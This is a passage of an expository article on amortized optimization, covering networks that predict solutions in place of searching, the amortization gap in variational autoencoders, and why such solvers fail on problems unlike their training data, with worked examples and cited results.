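# When networks trained to predict solutions become internal optimizers, and how they fail off-distribution

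## Predicting a solution and searching for one

Solving an optimization problem means finding the best choice among many, such as the shortest route for a delivery van or the generator settings that meet a city's demand at the lowest cost. The usual method is to search, starting from one candidate and improving it until no better one turns up. People who repeatedly face the same kind of problem can instead use amortized optimization. They train a neural network on many problems of that kind, and the network then predicts a solution to each new one in a single pass. Such networks now fit statistical models, propose delivery routes and select robot movements.

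Predicting a solution is often thousands of times faster than searching for one, but it is less accurate, and the loss of accuracy tends to grow on problems unlike those in the training data. How much it grows depends partly on what the network computes. The network may have learned a smooth rule that maps problems to answers, or it may have learned to run a search of its own, and the two can behave very differently on an unfamiliar problem. They are hard to tell apart from their outputs alone, so it helps to begin with simple cases where the difference is clear.

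### The problem and two ways to solve it

Let x be the description of a problem, y a candidate solution, and f(y; x) the objective, a number that measures how bad y is as an answer to x. The solution is the candidate that makes the objective smallest:

y⋆(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses robot control as an example. The input x is the robot's joint angles and velocities, y is the torques to apply at the joints, and f scores those torques in that state, with lower scores being better. Each new x gives a new optimization problem, but the problems are similar to one another, and so are their solutions.

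Computing a square root is a much smaller example. Let x be a positive number and let f(y; x) = y³/3 − xy, for positive y. The slope of f with respect to y is y² − x, which is negative below √x and positive above it, so f is minimized at y⋆(x) = √x. This puts the task in the same form as routing or control, and anyone can check the answer by squaring it.

Direct optimization works on the objective when the problem arrives. Newton's method, for instance, divides the slope of f by its curvature (here 2y) and subtracts the result from the current guess, which simplifies to

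y ← (y + x/y)/2

Repeating this step from any positive guess leads to √x. A chess program that examines possible continuations before it moves is also a direct optimizer, but it searches over moves instead of numbers.

An amortized solver does its work beforehand. Suppose someone has solved two problems, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2, and draws a straight line through the answers, ŷ(x) = (x + 2)/3. Answering a new problem then takes one addition and one division, without using f. A neural network used this way has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, but it answers in the same way.

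### When training pays for itself

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the term to human thought. They pointed out that standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes twice the work, and they doubted that brains are so wasteful. In their first experiment, 146 people judged which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given what some of the others had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a sub-step. When people met the easier question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a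 modest correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people were also faster when the easier question came first.

This kind of reuse also affects which errors occur. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) modelled people as having a learned inference network that adapts to the questions they usually meet, and used it to explain when people give too little weight to new evidence or to their prior beliefs. They could shift which error appeared by changing the mix of questions in an experiment.

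Whether amortizing is worthwhile is a matter of arithmetic. If training costs D, and each problem then costs e_a with the network and e_h with the direct method, the network breaks even after

N = D / (e_h − e_a)

problems. If the network is no cheaper per problem, it never does. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, measured these quantities in joules for a routing problem with 50 customers and vehicles of limited capacity. Training one network took 4.62 million joules, and each problem then took 6.60. A conventional search program given ten seconds per problem used 40.69, so the network broke even after about 135,000 problems. But the same program, cut off after ten iterations, still met the study's quality requirement of staying within 5 percent of the best known routes, and it used only 0.184 joules. Against that opponent the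 training never pays. The result therefore says as much about the chosen baseline as about the network.

Amortized solvers often make up their training time sooner in statistical inference, because the usual direct method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is so slow. It draws a long chain of random samples to map out which parameter values fit the data. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), MCMC took 33 minutes on 500 small networks of linked nodes. An amortized solver took about 39 minutes to train and then under a second to handle all 500. At those rates, the two methods take the same total time at about 590 networks. For pairs of stars that eclipse each other, *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports that training takes roughly as many runs of the physical model as one MCMC fit of a single pair. By that count, training takes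 about as much computation as it saves on the first pair. Each MCMC fit takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores, while the trained solver takes 0.45 milliseconds.

All these figures apply only while the problems keep coming from the same source. If conditions change and the network needs retraining every R problems, as Afifi notes, it must save more than D/R per problem to have a lasting advantage.

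### What a solver uses, and what trains it

Amos sorts amortized solvers by two choices, which a designer can make independently. One is whether the solver has access to the objective when it answers. A fully amortized model, written ŷ_θ(x) with θ for its weights, maps the description x to a solution and never consults f. A semi-amortized model does consult f, usually over several steps. A standard version takes K gradient steps of size α from a learned starting point:

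ŷᵗ = ŷᵗ⁻¹ − α ∇f(ŷᵗ⁻¹; x), for t = 1, …, K

Here ∇f is the slope of the objective with respect to the candidate, and the output is the last iterate. Designers can also predict the starting point from x or replace the gradient step with a learned one.

The other choice concerns the training signal. Regression compares the prediction with a known solution, while objective-based training scores the prediction with f itself:

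regression: minimize over θ the average of ‖y⋆(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

objective-based: minimize over θ the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

Both averages are over problems x drawn from the training distribution p(x), which specifies what problems appear in training and how often.

Regression needs solved examples, so avoiding the work of solving problems requires solving many of them first. Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" situation. In their synthetic benchmark, producing 7,000 good solutions took 28,118 seconds, and training on them took 190 seconds. Regression also penalizes a prediction for its distance from the known solution, but the user cares about its objective value. In the square-root problem at x = 1, regression penalizes predictions of 0.5 and 1.5 equally because they are equally far from the answer, yet 1.5 is 40 percent worse by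 the objective. The mismatch is greater when a problem has several solutions, because regression can average them, and the average of two good routes around a lake may run through the water.

Objective-based training needs no solved examples. At x = 2.25 the line predicts 1.417, where the slope y² − x is about −0.24. Because this slope is negative, a larger y would lower the objective, so training would adjust the line to predict a larger y there. However, many objectives have poor local optima, candidates that no small change improves, and training can settle in one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore started with regression on rough solutions that take little computation, then switched to training on the objective. They report a saving in total preparation time of up to 59-fold compared with regression on solutions that take much more computation. The simplest version of their method took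 longer than training on the objective alone to reach the same performance (480 seconds against 180), but with full training it ended at a clearly better average objective.

### One line, three solvers

The line (x + 2)/3 came from problems at x = 1 and x = 4. Suppose its training distribution covers the numbers between them. Then a problem at x = 2.25 is ordinary. A problem at x = 100 is off-distribution, meaning that it is very rare in the training distribution or, as here, absent from it.

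Three solvers can use this line's value as their estimate y of the square root of x. The first outputs the estimate unchanged. The second applies exactly two Newton steps to it. The third applies Newton steps until y² is within 0.1 percent of x, a test that doesn't require the true square root.

| x | √x | Line alone | Line and two steps | Line and steps until the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
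| 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.417 | 1.500 | 1.500 (2 steps) |
| 100 | 10 | 34 | 11.94 | 10.00 (4 steps) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,334 | 837 | 100.00 (8 steps) |

At x = 2.25 the line is off by about 6 percent, which may be good enough. At x = 100 it gives more than three times the right answer, and nothing about the line indicates the error. Starting from 34, the Newton steps give 18.47, 11.94, 10.16 and 10.00. The early steps are slow because x/y is tiny when the guess y is far too high, so each step does little more than halve the guess. The method becomes fast only near the root.

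The two-step solver degrades outside the range 1 to 4 because a worse starting guess requires more steps, and its number of steps is fixed. Within that range, the line starts close enough to the root that two steps are ample. Even where it degrades, the two-step solver does far better than the line alone. The open-ended solver stays accurate at x = 10,000 but takes longer to run. At x = 2.25, the two-step and open-ended solvers carry out the same two steps and return the same number, so no test on that problem could distinguish them.

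The example is an easy case for direct optimization because the objective has only one local minimum for positive y, and Newton's method converges to it from any positive start. On an objective with many local minima, a solver that starts from a bad first guess can converge to a poor solution and still pass its stopping test.

Squaring 34 gives 1,156, which exposes the line's error. More generally, Amos says users can often check a prediction against the objective or its optimality conditions, even when the network has failed badly, and hand the flagged problems to a slower solver. He also distinguishes two ways of building semi-amortized models. In the example, the line came first and the steps were added later, which is a warm start. A designer could instead train the line and the two steps together, scoring only the final output. This might produce a different line that predicts less well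 by itself but gives the steps a better starting point.

Two recent works put the trade between prediction and refinement on firmer ground. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, analysed a solver that stores solved problems, looks up the nearest one and takes K gradient steps from its solution. For objectives that curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the number of stored solutions that suffices for an error of at most ε grows like

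(ρᴷ / ε)ᵈ

where d is the number of quantities that describe a problem and ρ, which is below 1, reflects how fast the steps converge. With K = 0 the solver is fully amortized, and halving the permitted error multiplies the memory in this bound by 2ᵈ. Each refinement step multiplies it by ρᵈ. If ρ is one half and d is 10, a single step does the work of a thousandfold increase in memory. The guarantee holds only inside the bounded region that the stored problems cover.

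The other work, *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), is experimental. In it, a fully amortized network did substantially worse than solvers with built-in iterations on the same problem. The paper also shows why designers often fix a small number of steps. The solver whose steps were all trained together could not go beyond ten, because training stores every intermediate step and the GPU ran out of memory.

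### From inference to systems that act

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, carried the distinction over to AI systems that learn from reward. They treat the choice of action as a problem of the form above, with a quantity L to maximize that combines expected reward with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. An "iterative" method, their name for what is here direct optimization, finds the best action parameters θ afresh in each state. An amortized method finds one set of network weights φ for all the states in its data:

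iterative: maximize L(θ) for the state at hand

amortized: maximize over φ the average of L(φ) across the data

Planning algorithms, which simulate the consequences of possible action sequences before acting, are mostly iterative. Model-free methods, which train a network to map states directly to actions or to estimates of their value, are amortized. Millidge repeated this mapping in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) but warned that it is imperfect. For example, some methods from control theory compute a new policy for each state.

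By the same test, an ordinary image classifier is amortized, since it maps a picture to a label in one pass. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) extends the category to learned optimizers, networks that produce the update steps for training other models, because these amortize the update rule. It also includes in-context learning, in which a language model handles a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The labels "amortized" and "direct" describe how a system gets its answers as seen from outside, and do not settle whether an amortized network has learned to run a direct optimizer internally.

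Most working systems that use direct optimization combine it with prediction. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to choose a move. The networks' predictions allowed the search to skip most of a tree too large to explore in full, while the search compensated for errors in those predictions.

A system can also decide case by case how much to search. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for statistical inference on tens of thousands of datasets. A network first predicts the plausible parameter values for a dataset. The system then measures how far the dataset's summary statistics lie from those of the training data, and accepts the prediction unless the distance falls among the largest 5 percent seen in training. For a flagged dataset, it reweights the predicted values using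 the actual statistical model and runs a diagnostic to check whether the reweighting is reliable. If it isn't, the system runs MCMC, starting the chains from the network's predictions. Li and colleagues caution that the network may still predict poorly for a dataset close to the training data. The system would accept such a prediction without running the later checks.

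## The amortization gap in variational autoencoders

When a direct method is computationally feasible, researchers can run it on the same problems as a network and measure how far the network's predictions fall short. This shortfall, the amortization gap, is the loss in objective value from using the network's prediction instead of the best solution of the same form for that problem. Researchers have studied it extensively in variational autoencoders (VAEs), models that learn to generate data such as images. One of a VAE's two networks is an amortized solver. Because the VAE's objective has an exact meaning in probability theory, researchers can separate this solver's error from other errors.

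### The model and its objective

A VAE treats each observation x, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, as generated from a latent variable z, a short list of unobserved numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, which for digits might include slant or stroke thickness. The model draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution in each dimension. A neural network called the decoder then converts z into a distribution over pictures, p(x | z).

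Training should adjust the decoder until the model gives the training pictures high probability. The probability of one picture takes in every z that could have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

If z had only K possible values, this integral would be a sum of K terms. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that the integral is generally impossible to compute exactly when z is continuous. We also need the integral to infer which values of z probably produced a given picture, because the posterior distribution over those values, p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x), has p(x) in its denominator.

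VAEs therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(z), the approximate posterior. The usual choice is a factorized Gaussian, which has one mean and one variance for each latent number and no correlations between them. To see how good a given q is, write p(x, z) for p(x | z) p(z). At every z, p(x) equals p(x, z) / p(z | x). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z), and averaging over values of z drawn from q gives

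log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)]

where E_q stands for that average. The first term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, written L[q], and a computer can estimate it by drawing samples from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so L[q] is never greater than log p(x). Since the left side does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO must also bring q closer to the posterior.

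This is an optimization problem of the kind described earlier. The picture x is the problem, the means and variances in q are the candidate solution, and the objective to minimize is −L[q]. The amortized solver is the VAE's second network, the encoder, which takes in the picture and outputs the means and variances. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average ELBO. The encoder thus gets objective-based training, but the objective changes as the decoder learns.

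### Two sources of error

Let q be the distribution that the encoder outputs for a picture, and q\* the best distribution of the same form for that picture. Adding and subtracting L[q\*] splits the total shortfall, the inference gap, into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap

The approximation gap comes from the restricted form of q. If q is a single Gaussian, for example, it can't match a posterior with two separate peaks. The amortization gap comes from the encoder, which uses one set of weights for all pictures and so may not output the best Gaussian for a particular one.

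A model with a single latent number can show the amortization gap alone. Let z follow a standard normal distribution, and let x be z plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the approximation gap is zero for every x. Suppose an encoder has learned the correct variance everywhere and the correct mean for x between −3 and 3, a range that covers about 97 percent of the data, but its mean levels off at 1.5 for larger x. Since both Gaussians have variance 1/2, the KL divergence between them, which is the amortization gap, equals the squared difference of their means. At x = 2 the gap is zero. At x = 5 the encoder's mean is 1.5 and the correct one is 2.5, so the gap is 1. At x = 10 the gap is (5 − 1.5)², or 12.25. These errors would barely change the average gap over ordinary data, because such large values of x are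 rare.

These gaps are in nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. A difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

### Measuring the gap picture by picture

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) introduced this split for VAEs in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* and measured both parts. They trained models on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They reduced the photographs to one bit per colour channel, which made it feasible to check their estimates of log p(x).

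They found q\* without using the encoder. For each picture, they started from the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and adjusted the means and variances by gradient steps on the ELBO. They stopped when the average ELBO over 100 steps had failed to beat its previous best ten times in a row. Because this is slow, they used 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and only 100 from CIFAR. They estimated log p(x) by computing two lower bounds from many weighted samples and taking the higher one.

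For CIFAR with a factorized Gaussian, the three quantities were −816.9 for the estimate of log p(x), −831.65 for the ELBO with the best Gaussian, and −869.12 for the ELBO with the encoder's Gaussian. Hence

approximation gap = −816.9 − (−831.65) = 14.75 nats

amortization gap = −831.65 − (−869.12) = 37.47 nats

The encoder's error thus makes up 72 percent of the total of 52.22 nats. The same subtraction gives the other rows.

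| Training data | log p(x), estimated | Best Gaussian | Encoder's Gaussian | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | −816.9 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The two errors are about equal on MNIST digits, and the encoder's share grows on harder data. The amortization gap in nats is larger on CIFAR partly because each image has 3,072 binary values, compared with 784 in MNIST. But even per value, the gap is about seven times as large. The CIFAR networks also had a different, convolutional design, which may explain some of the difference.

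The likely measurement errors are too small to overturn the CIFAR result. If the search for q\* stopped too early, the true amortization gap is larger than 37.47. The estimate of log p(x) could be too low, which would make the approximation gap look too small, but Cremer and colleagues found the estimate accurate to within about 1 nat on images simulated from the model.

They also trained models with a more flexible q, formed by passing a Gaussian through a series of learned, invertible transformations. On CIFAR this cut the approximation gap to 1.60 nats, while the amortization gap was 42.12 nats, so nearly all of the remaining error came from the encoder.

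### How the two networks affect each other

One remedy is a larger encoder. When Cremer and colleagues widened its layers from 200 units to 500, the amortization gap for factorized Gaussians fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, but the approximation gap did not improve.

A flexible q can also help the encoder, because the transformations that make q flexible add trainable weights. One experiment isolated this effect by training a VAE on MNIST and freezing its decoder, which kept the true posteriors the same. The original encoder was then replaced with new, deliberately weak ones that had no hidden layers. Switching from a factorized Gaussian to a flexible q reduced the amortization gap by 30 nats, from 43.22 to about 13, and the approximation gap by less than 2. Gains that researchers had credited to a better-shaped q may therefore have come largely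 from better prediction by the encoder.

The decoder also affects the gaps, because it determines the true posterior. Training rewards a high ELBO, and one way to raise the ELBO is to learn a decoder whose posteriors are nearly Gaussian. In the MNIST model trained with factorized Gaussians, the best Gaussian for each picture came within 1.43 nats of log p(x). In the model trained with a flexible q, the best Gaussian fell 24.60 nats short, because training had not pushed that decoder toward Gaussian posteriors. Larger decoders also adapted more closely, with approximation gaps of 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats for zero, two and four hidden layers.

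This qualifies the finding that encoders cause most of the error. The approximation gap is small partly because the decoder learns to keep the true posterior close to the distributions q can represent. A small gap also doesn't imply a good model. The main experiments began training with a reduced weight on the term that keeps q spread out, and raised it gradually. Without this schedule, the total gap on Fashion-MNIST was smaller, 4.34 nats against 7.28, but the estimate of log p(x) was also about 5 nats lower. Inference had become easier, but the model of the data was worse.

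### New pictures of the same kind

All the results so far are for images in the encoder's training set, so an encoder could score perfectly by memorizing the answers.

Cremer and colleagues checked this by tracking the gaps during training on Fashion-MNIST, using 100 training images and 100 held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same for both, so the posteriors of the new images were no harder to match. But the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried. The larger encoder, which had looked like an improvement, had a clearly lower ELBO on the held-out images than a model with a flexible q, even though the two models reached similar values of log p(x).

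In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) found that the total inference gap on MNIST test images was 8.54 nats with a standard encoder and 11.32 with a larger one. This total includes the approximation gap, which they did not measure separately. They also found that a larger encoder can make the decoder worse, as the model with the larger encoder had a test log-likelihood half a nat lower. Cremer and colleagues had seen no such loss in their comparison, so the effect may depend on the dataset and the networks.

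*A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) offers a plausible explanation for why the encoder overfits more than the decoder. The encoder receives the same images in every pass through the training data. The decoder receives values of z drawn at random from q, so it rarely gets the same input twice, which makes memorizing harder. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, also concluded that amortized inference is usually the main source of overfitting in VAEs, and proposed a training objective to counter it.

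Shu and colleagues tried to make the encoder smoother, so that similar pictures get similar outputs. One method adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, and another caps the size of its weights. Applying the noise to half of the training objective reduced the test inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of object silhouettes. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. Test log-likelihood improved on all three datasets.

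They also worked out what the noise does in an idealized case. If the encoder could represent any function, and each true posterior had the permitted form, the best encoder would output

η(x) = Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) ηᵢ

Here ηᵢ is the correct answer for training picture xᵢ, in a suitable parametrization, and the weights w are positive, sum to one and are largest for the training pictures nearest to x. The encoder would then be a smoothed lookup table. This helps with new pictures that lie among the training pictures but not with those far away, because an average of training answers stays within their range. In the model with one latent number, training inputs between −3 and 3 have correct means between −1.5 and 1.5, so no weighted average of them can reach 5, the correct mean for x = 10. Real encoders are not bound by this formula and may go wrong in other ways.

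### Pictures of a different kind

An encoder given an image very different from its training data still outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance may be small. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes the result as "confidently wrong posterior inferences". It proposes sampling several plausible sets of encoder weights instead of training a single set.

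Such errors also make it hard to tell what the decoder has learned. Mattei and Frellsen argued in 2018 for refitting the encoder at test time by keeping the decoder fixed and continuing to train the encoder on the new data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) applies this to models trained on Fashion-MNIST and then given MNIST digits. The original encoder mapped the digits to latent values that produced samples like the training data. After refitting, the encoder placed them outside the region that clothing occupies, where the model's output showed that it could not reconstruct them plausibly. The decoder's variance was designed to behave sensibly away from the training data, so the decoder already contained the information that the digits were foreign, but the original encoder's predictions had hidden it.

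Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, turned the encoder's error into a detector. The obvious way to detect foreign pictures is to flag those to which the model gives a low probability, and it fails badly. Their VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST needed an average of 3.20 bits per pixel to describe new clothing pictures but only 2.18 for digits, so it treated the digits as more probable. It also reconstructed them well. Their alternative keeps the decoder fixed, re-optimizes q for the one picture at hand, starting from the encoder's output, and records the improvement:

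LR(x) = L[q̂] − L[q]

where q̂ is the re-optimized distribution. This likelihood regret is the amortization gap of a single input. (In practice they compared tighter estimates of log p(x) based on several samples, so the recorded values are not exactly differences in ELBO.)

Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen foreign picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

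| Trained on | Foreign pictures | Low likelihood as the test | Likelihood regret as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.201 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the amortization gap grows off-distribution. With a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a random digit almost always had a larger gap than a random piece of clothing, although the digit's likelihood was usually higher. When some problems have better optimal values than others, users of an amortized solver therefore can't judge a prediction by its objective value alone. A prediction for an easy off-distribution problem can score well even though a much better solution exists.

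The last two rows show that data from outside the training distribution does not always produce a large gap. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results to texture, since photographs of faces and scenes closely resemble CIFAR photographs. To the encoder, these images may differ only slightly from its training data, even though a person could tell the datasets apart at a glance.

Two further tests support reading the score as a measure of the encoder's error. Re-optimizing the decoder along with the encoder lowered the score for house numbers from 0.875 to 0.195, because a decoder that can change to suit one picture can fit any picture. Detection also became slightly worse with large VAEs that overfitted CIFAR, because an overfitted encoder has a larger gap on ordinary test pictures too, which makes foreign ones stand out less.

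### When one function can fit every case

Whether a large enough encoder with enough data can remove the gap depends on the statistical model, as Margossian and Blei (2023) proved in *Amortized Variational Inference*. They considered datasets in which each observation xₙ has its own latent variable zₙ and all observations share unknown parameters θ. Direct optimization can choose a separate answer νₙ for each observation, but amortization must find one function f with f(xₙ) = νₙ for all n. The first obstacle is that f gives identical observations identical answers. If two equal observations have different best answers, no network of any size can match both.

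Their main theorem says that, in general, such an f exists exactly when the model has the form

p(θ) ∏ₙ p(zₙ | θ) p(xₙ | zₙ, θ)

In a standard VAE, each observation depends only on its own latent variable and the shared parameters, so the amortization gap can in principle close on a given dataset. A hidden Markov model lacks this structure because each latent state depends on the one before. Two days with the same weather reading can require different inferences about their latent states because the days around them differ. Giving the network a few neighbouring readings is not enough in general. The gap closes only if the network receives the whole series, and then inference is no longer amortized. A time series in which each latent variable depends on the previous observation is an intermediate case. There, a network that received only the current observation did not close the gap even with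 20 units per layer, while one that also received the previous observation closed it with four units per layer.

One of their examples can be solved by hand. Let each zₙ follow a standard bell curve, and let xₙ be θ + τzₙ plus noise of variance σ². The best mean for zₙ is

τ (xₙ − x̄) / (σ² + τ²)

where x̄ is the average of all the observations, and the best variance is the same for every n. The ideal function is a straight line for the mean and a constant for the variance, three numbers in total, however large the dataset. On 10,000 simulated observations, learning this line reached the same ELBO as fitting every observation separately, in about a tenth of the time.

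But the formula contains x̄, so the line is ideal only for the dataset that produced it. Suppose τ = σ = 1. If the observations average 0, the best mean for an observation of 3 is 1.5. In a new dataset that averages 4, the best mean for the same observation is −0.5, but the old line still gives 1.5. A theorem that the gap can vanish on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays closed when the data shift. Margossian and Blei list accuracy on held-out data as an open question.

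Even on the original data, training may not find the ideal function. In a nonlinear version of the example, a network with four units per layer could close the gap, but some runs had not converged after 20,000 steps, depending on the random starting weights. Margossian and Blei suggest optimizing the answers separately for a few steps after training to see whether the ELBO rises. A rise shows that the encoder was not at the optimum, but the absence of one is less conclusive because improvement on a difficult objective may take many steps to appear.

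### Refining the encoder's output

The gradient steps that reveal the amortization gap can also reduce it. A semi-amortized VAE takes these steps on the ELBO, starting from the encoder's means and variances. In the model with one latent number, the slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean m is x − 2m. At x = 10 the encoder's mean is 1.5, so the slope is 7, and a step size of 0.25 moves the mean to 3.25. Two more steps move it to 4.125 and then 4.56. The gap falls from 12.25 nats to 3.06, then 0.77, then 0.19. The steps work as well at x = 10 as at x = 2 because they follow the slope of the ELBO itself, which does not depend on the encoder's training data.

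*Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of building this refinement into training. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman trained the encoder on the ELBO of its own unrefined output and the decoder on the ELBO of the refined output, so the encoder was not trained to produce answers that are easy to improve. The semi-amortized autoencoder of Kim, Wiseman, Miller and others (2018) trains both networks together by passing the training signal back through the refinement steps, which requires estimates of how the slope itself changes. The iterative inference network of Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) replaces the fixed gradient step with a trained network that takes the current means and variances and the slope of the ELBO, and outputs new means and variances. This can take fewer steps than plain gradient ascent,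 but an unfamiliar picture may produce slopes unlike those the network learned from.

The 2019 paper refines the first of these methods. Gradient ascent produces a series of approximate posteriors and normally discards all but the last. Shu and colleagues kept samples from the whole series and combined them in a weighted average, which is still a valid lower bound on log p(x). Training the decoder on this bound gave consistently better models than using the last distribution alone.

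Refinement is limited off-distribution because it improves q but leaves the decoder fixed. If the decoder was trained on images of clothing and the input is a digit, refinement closes the amortization gap by finding the best account of the digit that a model of clothing allows, but the resulting latent values may not be meaningful.

More recently, Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, studied how the encoder's error affects what the whole model learns in VAEs for drug development. In these models, the decoder is a known model of how a drug moves through the body, and the latent variables describe individual patients. They split Cremer's amortization gap into the error that would remain with the best possible encoder weights and the optimization gap, which is the error added by incomplete training. They proved that if the encoder's error persists, the estimates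 for the patient population can remain wrong by up to an amount proportional to the square root of the two parts combined. Cutting the encoder's error in nats to a quarter therefore only halves this bound.

Rohleff and Schropp avoid the problem by reweighting samples instead of taking gradient steps. Their algorithm draws K samples for each patient from a distribution centred on the encoder's output, and weights each sample by how well it fits the actual model. Under the theorem's conditions, which include bounded estimates, the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The theorem makes no assumption about how well the encoder has trained, but a worse encoder makes the constant in front of 1/K larger, so the same accuracy requires more samples. The theorems cover the patients in the dataset used for fitting, and they did not test an encoder on a different population.

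## What training leaves undecided outside its distribution

An encoder that did well on pictures of clothing went badly wrong on handwritten digits, although nothing in its training results pointed to the problem. The same can happen to any amortized solver, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. The training loss weights problems by how often they occur in training.
2. Many functions give nearly the same answers on those problems and different answers elsewhere.
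3. The loss cannot choose among these functions, so the architecture and the training procedure do.

So a small average gap in training does not bound the error outside the training distribution. A solver may still do well on unfamiliar problems, but its training results can't establish that it will.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the definition of the loss, and a little arithmetic shows how much it leaves open. Let ε be the average amortization gap over the training distribution, and let A be a set of problems with total probability P(A). Gaps are never negative, so

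average gap on A ≤ ε / P(A)

Suppose ε is 0.01 nats. If A makes up a tenth of the training problems, its average gap is at most 0.1 nats. If A makes up one problem in a million, the limit is 10,000 nats, which is useless in practice, and if A never occurs in training, there is no limit.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) works out a fuller version for networks that learn from simulated datasets to predict further observations. Let λ be the share of new tasks that the training distribution covers. The network's excess loss on the new tasks is then

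λ × (training terms + shift term) + mismatch term + (1 − λ) × off-support term

The training terms include the network's average error in training, and the shift term reflects a change in the mix of tasks that training covered. The mismatch term is the error that comes from leaving some tasks out of training. Reducing the training error does not directly change the off-support term, which depends on what the network outputs on tasks outside the training support.

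The square-root problem illustrates the second premise. If a solver is trained on numbers between 1 and 4, adding any function that is zero in that range leaves the training loss unchanged, whatever the new solver outputs at x = 100. The best-known theorem about what networks can represent is also limited to a range of inputs. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) explains that the theorem guarantees some network comes within any chosen tolerance of a continuous function, but only on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

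Architecture then influences what happens beyond that set. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so far enough out in any direction it follows a straight line. In the VAE example with one latent number, the correct mean was x/2, and a ReLU network that had learned this line could follow it indefinitely. It can't follow the square root indefinitely, because the square root keeps rising but ever more slowly, so a line that slopes upward eventually ends up too high and a horizontal line ends up too low.

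The training procedure can also cause failures before the data change. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied solvers in which one network summarizes a dataset and a second turns the summary into a posterior. If part of the summary carries no information about some parameter early in training, the second network learns to ignore that part and output the prior for that parameter. The first network then receives almost no training signal to improve that part, and training can remain stuck for a long time. A common check is whether 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time, but it doesn't reveal this failure because intervals taken from the prior also contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

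### Built-in structure and broader training

One objection is that the right structure can force correct extrapolation. Sometimes it can. Newton's method finds the square root of 10,000 without any training on large numbers. Deep Sets, a network design for datasets whose order doesn't matter, applies one network φ to each observation, adds the results and passes the sum to a second network ρ:

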